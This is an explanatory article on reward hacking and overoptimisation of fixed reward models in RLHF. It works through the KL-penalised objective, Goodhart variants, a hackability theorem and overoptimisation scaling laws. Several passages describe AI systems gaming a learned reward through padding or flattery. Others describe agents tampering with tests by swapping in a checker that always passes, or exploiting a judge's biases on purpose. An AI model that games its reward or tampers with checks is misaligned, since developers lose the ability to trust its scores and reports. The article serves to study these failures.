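# Reward hacking of fixed reward models in language model training, and how it relates to internally rewarded learning

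## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to hack one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, an estimate of how good the answer is. To train a language model with one, developers fit the reward model to human judgements, freeze it, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The language model is called the policy, a term that also refers to the probabilities it gives to possible answers. Because the score is only an estimate, a policy can, with enough training, learn to produce answers that score higher without being any better, which is called reward hacking.

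The training method as a whole is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games before it was used on language models. The goals were easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. About 900 such choices, which took less than an hour, were enough to train a simulated robot to do backflips. Having a person score every attempt would have been far too expensive, so a network learned to predict people's choices and supplied the reward instead. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

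### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended it to general instructions and produced InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard.

The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning. GPT-3 had only learned to predict the next word of existing text, so OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained the model to imitate them, using a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that imitation has a practical limit, because good answers are expensive to write and, for qualities like tone or harmlessness, there is often no single correct answer to imitate.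 People can much more easily say which of two answers is better.

The next step is therefore to collect comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine answers. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

Then comes the reward model itself. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model, removed the last layer, which outputs word probabilities, and trained the network to output one score instead. To learn scores from choices, one needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

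P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that a labeller will pick A about 82% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

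Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for a pair, usually called the Bradley-Terry loss, is −log of the probability that the formula gives to the actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the labeller picked A and 1.70 if the labeller picked B. If the labeller picked B, the update lowers A's score relative to B's.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 predict the same 82% and fit the data equally well. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself. Because labellers compare answers to the same prompt, we also can't tell from the data whether an answer that scores 2.0 on one prompt is better than an answer that scores 1.0 on another. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting all scores so that the contractors' demonstrations average 0.

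The policy is trained last, starting as a copy of the fine-tuned model. It generates answers to about 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels, and the reward model scores each answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes high-scoring answers more probable, in small steps. At this stage, the policy learns about quality only from the scores, without any new human judgements. Developers can later collect comparisons of the improved policy's answers and fit a new reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons used answers from the earlier, supervised models.

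The recipe works. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### The objective

Developers rarely train on the score alone in RLHF. The standard objective, which the policy π should make as large as possible, is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy generates for it, and E[r(x, y)] is the average score over many prompts and answers. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference policy π_ref, normally the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning started. The KL divergence measures this drift in nats. It is the average, over answers that the policy generates, of the logarithm of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. An answer that is 20 times as probable under the policy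 as under the reference policy contributes log 20, about 3 nats. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty, so with β = 0.1 that answer loses 0.3 points of reward.

When β is zero, only the score counts, and when β is very large, the policy hardly changes. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was fitted on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. However, the penalty does not depend on answer quality, so a drift of 3 nats incurs the same penalty whether the answers got better or worse.

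The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect which policy is best, because adding 100 to every score raises the objective by 100 for every policy.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a third term, which rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. They added it because plain RLHF had made the model worse on some standard language benchmarks.

### Proxy reward, true reward and overoptimisation

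The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, and the true reward is the quality that score is meant to measure. In RLHF, the proxy reward is the reward model's output, and the true reward is something like what careful people would think of the answer.

A reward model can predict a labeller's choices nearly as well as another labeller can. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of the choices of other labellers. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. These figures are for answers like those in the comparison data, but reinforcement learning moves the policy towards different answers.

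Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise the true reward. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward stalls or falls. A policy can hack the proxy reward before that stage. For example, it might pad its answers while also making them more accurate. Both rewards would then rise, but part of the rise in the proxy reward would come from the padding.

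Detecting overoptimisation requires some measure of the true reward. Stiennon and colleagues used human labellers, who at first liked the summaries better as training went on and then much less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model, whose scores stand in for the true reward, and so could compare proxy and gold scores throughout training. Stiennon and colleagues also printed samples of heavily overoptimised summaries, a kind of text that their reward model had scored highly. The summary of a post by a Reddit user who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and the summaries of unrelated posts use many of the same phrases.

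Formal definitions of reward hacking differ on what counts as hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite order. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true 2). If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no two choices of rooms are ranked in opposite order, but only because the robot has so few policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one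 of the two rewards is constant.

Practically every reward model is hackable by this standard, so the definition is a poor guide to which ones will cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues call it conservative, since a reward model counts as hackable if a reversal exists, even if training would never reach it.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead define hacking relative to a base policy, which in RLHF is the fine-tuned model that training starts from. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward for the base policy's behaviour. For example, average car speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly the way people do. Hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This definition gives a clear threshold and rules out trivial cases, such as a "proxy" that is just the true reward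 with a minus sign. It also excludes a policy that learns to pad its answers and gets a much higher score while staying exactly as useful as before. Under the looser definition above, this is hacking. The looser definition fits language models better, because a developer who sees the score rise will want to know whether the answers improved.

### Exploiting a score and tampering with it

People also use "reward hacking" for a different kind of behaviour, such as a coding agent editing the tests it is supposed to pass. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates the two. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a reward function that gives high reward to bad behaviour. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward: the human feedback, the reward model's observations or code, or the memory that stores the reward. For example, a flaw in the game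 Super Mario World lets players run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A more accurate reward model helps against gaming. It does nothing against an agent that can overwrite the score, where the remedy is secure software and hardware. (Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of hacking and find the boundary imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering too.)

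*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) sorts examples of reward hacking from eleven public datasets by type. Padding and flattery target a judgement of quality. Test suites can be either exploited or tampered with. A program that lists the expected outputs without solving the problem exploits a weak test but leaves it intact. A program that replaces the checking function with one that always reports success tampers with the test itself.

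A policy that only writes text for a frozen reward model to score lacks the access that tampering requires, so any exploit has to work through the text of the answer. Freezing the reward model also rules out what *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls feedback tampering, where an agent influences how its reward function is updated, because a frozen model gets no updates.

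### Training the reward together with the policy

The network that gives the reward can also train at the same time as the policy, instead of being frozen. It is often a discriminator, a classifier whose output becomes the reward. Suppose a simulated robot receives a random label from 1 to 10 and then moves. The discriminator takes a recording of the movement and outputs a probability for each label, and the robot's reward is high when the correct label gets a high probability. Over time the robot should learn ten distinct movements and the discriminator should learn to tell them apart. Early on, the discriminator has had almost no training, so the reward is mostly noise and changes with every update. This setting is called internally rewarded reinforcement learning (IRRL), and the 2023 paper on it uses "reward hacking" in a different sense from the one here. Christiano and colleagues also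 updated their reward model throughout the run, but they fitted it to fresh human comparisons.

### Where learned reward models remain in 2026

For many tasks, a developer no longer needs a learned reward model. A program can compare a maths answer with the known solution or run code against tests. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on such verifiable rewards, or on rubrics, as a standard stage of training, and its own runs use no KL penalty. These rewards are proxies too. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that a checker of final answers gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a correct guess with invented reasoning.

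Rubric scores combine a learned model's judgments with a fixed rule for adding them up. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one language model writes a list of criteria for a prompt, another marks each as met or not, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. With weights 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets only the first and third criteria scores 4/6, or 0.67.

Fully learned reward models are still used mainly where nobody can write a checker, as in conversation and open-ended writing. NVIDIA's published training recipes show this division of labour. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) uses verifiable rewards in its primary stage, then adds a separate RLHF stage to improve instruction following and general interaction quality. In the RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the reward model is a large language model that compares pairs of answers to the same prompt. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), by contrast,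 combines chat and safety with maths and code in one verifiable-reward stage.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested whether rules could replace reward models completely by varying the training prompts and the source of the reward separately. Models kept improving on open-ended prompts only when trained with a reward model, while improvement with a verifier levelled off regardless of the training prompts. The source of the reward made little difference in maths and code, where training on chat prompts with a reward model did nearly as well as training on maths with a verifier. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and answered in a single turn without extended reasoning, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems.

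## Why does optimising a fixed reward model lead to answers people do not want?

A policy that trains for long enough on a fixed reward model tends to produce answers that score well but that people dislike. The reward model gives some answers the wrong score, and training makes the overrated ones more common. As they spread, the policy's output becomes less like the answers in the comparison data, and the scores become even less reliable.

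### Errors, selection and drift

Every reward model has errors, because comparison data covers a tiny share of the answers a language model could give. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. Ouyang and colleagues had rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. To score other answers, the reward model has to generalise from the features of the answers in its data.

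The data also has faults. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the reward depends on who the labellers are and what instructions they get, and that crowdworkers may favour particular varieties of a language. Wang and colleagues add that a single score can't preserve everything that makes an answer good. Very different answers can therefore get the same score.

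Training makes answers that the reward model scores too high more common and answers that it scores too low rarer. The errors therefore don't cancel out as they would in the average score of a large batch. Suppose a policy produces 100 answers of equal quality, and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average error over the batch is close to zero, but the highest-scoring answer has an expected error of about +1.25. Keeping that answer raises the expected score by about 1.25 without improving quality.

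Optimisation does damage by moving the policy's answers away from the reward model's training data. In ordinary machine learning, a developer tests a model on data drawn from the same source as its training data, so a low test error is good evidence that the model will work. A reward model, however, has to score the policy's answers, which change during training. According to Wang and colleagues, strong optimisation pushes the policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covers, where superficial features dominate the score. A frozen reward model is not trained on the new comparisons that would correct it.

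### The best policy under a KL penalty

For the standard objective, which subtracts a KL penalty from the score, we can work out exactly which policy is best, and so see what an error in the reward model does to it. For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers y:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), both terms fit inside one logarithm:

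J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) )

This looks almost like a KL divergence, except that the quantities π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z. Dividing by Z turns them into a proper probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. Korbak and colleagues discuss this result at length, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains the same short proof.

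The best policy gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. On this interpretation, a flawed reward model is misleading evidence, and β sets how much weight the evidence gets.

By the same formula, if the reward model overrates an answer by e points, that answer becomes exp(e/β) times as probable as it should be, relative to correctly scored answers. For an error of 0.5, this factor is 1.6 at β = 1, 148 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.05. Weakening the penalty can therefore make a minor flaw dominate, even though the reward model is unchanged.

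As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answer, or is shared among several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward model. A policy that always gives the same excellent answer has lost its variety, but it is not reward hacking. This section concerns cases where the highest-scoring answer is bad.

### A worked example with three answers

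This example is adapted from Gans (2026), *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. The policy can give only three answers to a prompt. A and B are common, and the reward model scores them correctly. C is rare and the worst of the three, but the reward model overrates it by 0.8. The last four columns give each answer's probability under π* as the penalty gets weaker.

| | True reward | Proxy reward | No optimisation | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
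|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.711 | 0.535 | 0.057 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.159 | 0.027 | 0.0001 |
| Answer C | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.130 | 0.438 | 0.943 |
| Expected true reward | | | 0.743 | 0.787 | 0.673 | 0.429 |
| Expected proxy reward | | | 0.76 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.18 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | | 0 | 0.33 | 1.32 | 3.51 |

The proxy reward rises throughout, but the true reward peaks at about 0.79 near β = 0.24 and then falls well below its starting point. A developer who tracked only the proxy reward would think the model was steadily improving.

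The true reward rises at first because C starts out so rare. A scores 0.3 more than B, and C scores 0.3 more than A, so C's probability relative to A's grows by the same factor as A's relative to B's. But A and B start out equally probable, while C starts out 24.5 times less probable than A. Early on, probability moves mostly from B to A, and each unit that moves raises the true reward by 0.3. By the time β has fallen to 0.1, B has almost no probability left. C can then gain probability only from A, and each unit that moves from A to C lowers the true reward by 0.5. C becomes more probable than A at β ≈ 0.094.

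In general, as 1/β increases, the expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true reward and the proxy reward over the answers the policy currently gives. Optimisation therefore helps as long as the better answers among these tend to have higher scores. In the example, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.75 over the reference policy's answers, which makes the reward model look good. By β = 0.2 the covariance is negative, although no score has changed. A good correlation on the reference policy's answers therefore shows only that a small amount of optimisation from the reference policy will help.

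This proxy is hackable by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states formally. It correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but the policy that maximises the proxy always gives C and gets a true reward of 0.4, compared with 0.743 for the reference policy.

The size of the error also matters. In Gans's original version, the proxy is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that C has a lot of, so C scores 0.64 and A scores 0.62. Because C leads by only 0.02, it doesn't overtake A until β falls to about 0.006. A developer could still reach the hack, but only by optimising far harder. Gans also proves that when the reward model is accurate, the KL-regularised policy is at least as good as the reference policy at every β. The fall in the table therefore comes entirely from the error in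 C's score.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

People often explain reward hacking with Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The differences matter for reward models because only some of the four can make the true reward fall.

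#### Regressional

Regressional Goodhart is the selection effect from the example of 100 equally good answers. The proxy equals the true reward plus noise, so choosing answers with a high proxy reward means choosing partly for quality and partly for noise that happened to raise the score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a formula for its size. Let X be the true reward, Z the noise and X + Z the proxy reward. Assume that X and Z are independent and that both follow normal distributions. (The formula also holds approximately if Z isn't normal but stays within narrow bounds.) Then the expected true reward of an answer with proxy reward p is

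E[X | X + Z = p] = E[X] + (p − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The term in brackets is how far the answer's score is above average. The fraction is the expected share of that difference that comes from the true reward. If the true reward has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, the share is 1/1.25, or 80%. An answer that scores 3 points above average is then expected to be 2.4 points better than average, with noise accounting for the other 0.6.

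This effect can't make the true reward fall, because the fraction is always positive. Even if the noise had nine times the variance of the true reward, 10% of every gain would be real. A higher score would still mean a better answer in expectation, and the developer would be right to keep optimising, if disappointed by the results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* draws the obvious conclusion from its own experiments, in which the true reward did fall: either the noise breaks the formula's assumptions, or another kind of Goodhart effect is at work. (Noise with heavy enough tails is one way to break them, since *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the two rewards can then be negatively correlated among the top scores.)

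The three-answer example violates the assumptions in a different way. The errors are 0 for A and B and 0.8 for C, so the error depends on the answer and happens to be largest for the worst one.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest of the four types to overcome, since Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. In the example above, the correction multiplies every above-average score by 0.8. This gives a more accurate estimate of quality but doesn't change which answer scores highest, so a policy trained on the corrected scores would still prefer the same answers.

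#### Extremal

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the system outside the range where the proxy tracked the goal. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length L, in hundreds of words, and equals 4L − L². Quality then peaks at 200 words and falls to zero at 400. The comparison data contains only answers of 50 to 150 words. In that range, a reward model equal to 0.75 + 2L is never off by more than 0.25, so it would pass any test on similar data. At 400 words, it gives a reward of 8.75 to an answer whose quality is zero. A policy trained to maximise this reward will write ever longer answers, which will improve up to 200 words and then get worse.

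Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. In this example, the rule is the same everywhere, but the fitted model is too simple to capture it. In other cases, the fitted model is right for the observed range, but a different rule applies outside it. Their example is wind speed, which increases with height differently above and below a certain boundary in the atmosphere. More data from the same range could in principle fix the first problem, but not the second.

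*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* names extremal Goodhart as the likely main reason the true reward fell in its experiments. It gives answer length as an example, noting that overly long answers had been a problem in related work. This explanation is an interpretation, since the experiments did not separate the four effects, but it is plausible because regressional Goodhart cannot be the only cause and the policies moved far from the reward model's training data.

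#### Causal

In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and a policy may then add length without adding information. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the grades without teaching the students anything and stops the grades from being a useful measure of learning.

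Choosing among existing answers carries less of this risk than training does. If the reference policy writes long answers mainly when it has a lot to say, then picking its longest answers will still pick informative ones. Reinforcement learning can teach the policy to write at length when it has little to say, so that length no longer indicates an informative answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* expects causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in its experiments, with the true reward rising less than the score suggests but not falling. That seems right as long as the padding is harmless, but once readers mind the extra length, the true reward falls.

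#### Adversarial

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent that exploits someone else's use of a measure to pursue its own goals. In the standard story, the authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it. With a reward model, the policy would be the second agent if it deliberately worked out how the model scores answers and aimed its own at the weak points.

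*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside in 2022 because its models were not capable enough, and warned that its results might not hold for more capable ones. That exclusion is harder to defend now. Wang and colleagues describe current models as able to reason about how they are evaluated, and list deliberate manipulation of a judge's biases as a separate form of reward hacking. But the three-answer example does not require this ability, because the formula for π* moves probability to C whether or not the policy has any concept of a reward model.

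### How rarely a proxy is safe to optimise

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues mentioned earlier implies that almost no imperfect proxy is safe to optimise if all policies are allowed.

A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, and such pairs are easy to find. Suppose the true rewards of three answers are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their proxy rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0. The proxy puts the answers in the right order and overrates only the middle one. One policy always gives the middle answer, while another gives the best answer 70% of the time and the worst answer 30% of the time. The first policy has a higher average proxy reward than the second (0.9 versus 0.7) but a lower average true reward (0.5 versus 0.7).

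| | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middle answer | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 70% best, 30% worst | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The true reward favours the mixture and the proxy favours the middle answer, so the proxy is hackable.

The same method gives a general proof for policies that can be mixed in this way. If a proxy is unhackable and neither reward is constant, some policy is best by both rewards and some policy is worst by both. For any other policy, one mixture of the best and worst matches it in true reward, and one matches it in proxy reward. In the example, these mixtures contain 50% and 90% of the best answer, respectively. If the two percentages differ, a mixture with any percentage between them, such as 70%, is better than the policy by one reward and worse by the other. If the proxy is unhackable, the two percentages must therefore be equal for every policy, so the proxy ranks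 all policies in the same order as the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues show that their result still holds if we exclude bad or erratic policies on the grounds that training will never settle on them. It holds if we consider only policies whose reward is within some small margin of the best, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given situation. It fails for finite sets of policies, where some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists. However, the proof doesn't give developers a way to learn that proxy from human comparisons.

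The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Language models fit both assumptions if we cap the length of answers and count all the text so far as the situation. The theorem also assumes that the set of available policies has "volume", meaning that it contains some policy whose probabilities can all be adjusted slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The set of all policies that give every token a nonzero probability has this property. Language models do give every token a nonzero probability, but one network can't produce every such policy, because there are vastly more possible answers than its billions of parameters. So the theorem strictly covers only an idealised language model that can adjust each probability freely. For infinite sets of policies without volume, Skalse and colleagues give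 one example in which an unhackable proxy exists and one in which it doesn't.

A bigger limitation is that training may never reach a reversal. In the example above, the proxy ranks the three answers correctly. Under the formula for π*, weakening the penalty moves probability towards higher-scoring answers, which here are also the better ones, so the true reward never falls at any β. Skalse and colleagues note that some reversals involve behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to find, and they suggest that future work weigh reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. The theorem still means that a developer can't show that an imperfect reward model is safe under every possible course of optimisation.

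### Why a low training error is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out of its training data. In the example with answers A, B and C, the reward model would pass this test easily. Its average error over the reference policy's answers is only 0.016, because it overrates C by 0.8 and C appears 2% of the time. If we draw two different answers from the reference policy, the reward model gives the better one a higher score in 92% of cases.

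A policy that maximises this reward model's score always gives C. It earns a true reward of 0.4, while always giving A would earn 0.9. The policy's regret, the gap between its true reward and that of the best possible policy, is therefore 0.5, which is the largest possible here.

Making C rarer can bring the training error as close to zero as we like without changing the regret. If C had a reference probability of one in a million, the average error would be less than 0.000001, but the policy that maximises the score would still always give C. So no average error above zero guarantees low regret when optimisation is unlimited.

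A KL penalty helps, but the rarity of a bad answer protects less than one might expect. The bad answer, C, overtakes A once exp(0.3/β) exceeds the ratio of A's original probability to C's. If C starts at 2%, this happens when β falls below about 0.094. If C starts at one in a million, which is 20,000 times rarer, β has to fall only about four times lower, to about 0.023.

A fixed β guarantees a limit on the average error after training, but the limit is weak. If the scores span a range of R, no answer is more than exp(R/β) times as probable under π* as under the reference policy. The average error over the trained policy's answers is therefore at most exp(R/β) times the average error over the reference policy's answers. In the three-answer example, R is 0.6, and at β = 0.05 the factor is about 163,000. To guarantee an average error below 0.1 after training, a developer would need an average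 error below about 0.0000006 before it.

A bound on the largest error would be far more useful than a bound on the average error. If the proxy reward is within ε of the true reward for every possible answer, even the policy that maximises the proxy has a regret of at most 2ε. Nobody can check such a bound for a language model, because that would require knowing the true reward of some 10^470 answers.

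The argument against relying on average error holds only if some overrated answer is rare in the data and training can reach it. Language models almost certainly meet the first condition, because the comparisons cover so few of the possible answers. The second is less certain, because the formula for π* describes the best policy in theory, while actual training can reinforce only the answers that the policy produces. If an answer has a probability of one in a trillion, the policy will in practice never produce it, so training can't reinforce it. But gradual drift can make such answers likely enough for the policy to produce. For example, a policy that learns to write slightly longer answers will start to produce some that are longer still, and if those score higher too, training will reinforce them. How far this goes before quality suffers depends on the reward model, the policy and the training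 method, and only experiments can measure it.

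## How far can a fixed reward model be optimised before quality falls?

In experiments, how far a reward model can be optimised before quality falls depends on the model and the optimisation method. Quality peaks later when the reward model is larger or has more training data. Within one method, quality follows a simple curve that researchers can fit and extrapolate.

### The founding experiment

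Finding where quality peaks requires measuring it many times during training, which would take too many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI therefore replaced human labellers with a gold model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They produced 100,000 comparisons by labelling the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as the better one. After setting aside 10% for testing, they used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

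The experiments used two methods of optimisation: reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs, and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy. A larger n means stronger optimisation.

Best-of-n also moves the output away from the reference policy, and we can calculate how far. Rank the reference policy's answers by proxy score, and let u be the fraction that score below a given answer. For one random answer, u is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, its density is n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under this density. Since log u averages −1/n, the result is

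KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-10 therefore costs 1.4 nats, best-of-1,000 costs 5.9 and best-of-60,000 costs 10.0.

### The two curves

Gao and colleagues set the reference policy's average gold score to zero and plotted the gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence. A different formula fitted each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

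Here α and β are fitted constants that depend on the method and the reward model. This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. A larger α makes the gold score climb faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner.

The peak is where the derivative is zero, which means α − 2βd = 0 for best-of-n and α − β log d − β = 0 for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
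| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about best-of-150. It falls back to its starting value at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million answers per prompt.

The peak for reinforcement learning is much more sensitive to the constants than the best-of-n peak, because they appear in an exponent. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the reinforcement learning peak from 20 nats to 106, but the best-of-n peak only from 1.6 nats to 2.8. A small error in the fitted β can therefore put the predicted peak of a PPO run far from the true one.

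For weak optimisation, the gain in true reward is proportional to √KL because the gain is linear in the strength of optimisation, while the KL divergence is quadratic. Let s be this strength, defined as 1 divided by the penalty coefficient, and let r be the proxy reward. Under the formula for the best policy π*, when s is small, the true reward rises by about s times the covariance between the true and proxy rewards, and the KL divergence grows as s²·Var(r)/2. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, also derive the next term, which gives a gain of A√KL + B·KL. When B is negative, this has the same shape as the best-of-n formula.

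*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives an upper limit on how much optimisation can raise the average reward. If a reward has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's under the reference policy, no policy, however it is trained, can raise the average by more than √(2σ²·KL), where σ² measures the reward's spread and KL is the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The limit applies to both the proxy reward and the true reward, so it explains why gains slow down but not why the true reward eventually falls.

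Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. When they then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, the formula predicted the new gold scores well. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. They fitted it to the early part of each run and checked it against the later part, but they had already seen the later part when they chose the formula. The formula also can't be right near the start of a run, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes that problem but made the extrapolations substantially worse.

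Optimising against a flawed proxy does not always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues on other possible patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models could be optimised further before quality fell. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-n constants changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant and β fell as the reward model grew. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak gold score for reward models of different sizes.

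Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, though the constants did not change with the amount of data according to a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. Larger reward models did not need much less data to pass the 2,000-comparison threshold. This contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, so the threshold may be specific to this setup. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and the amount of data used to train them.

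Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited the reward model's errors faster. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is weak evidence about frontier models, because the comparison covered only two sizes, both small by current standards.

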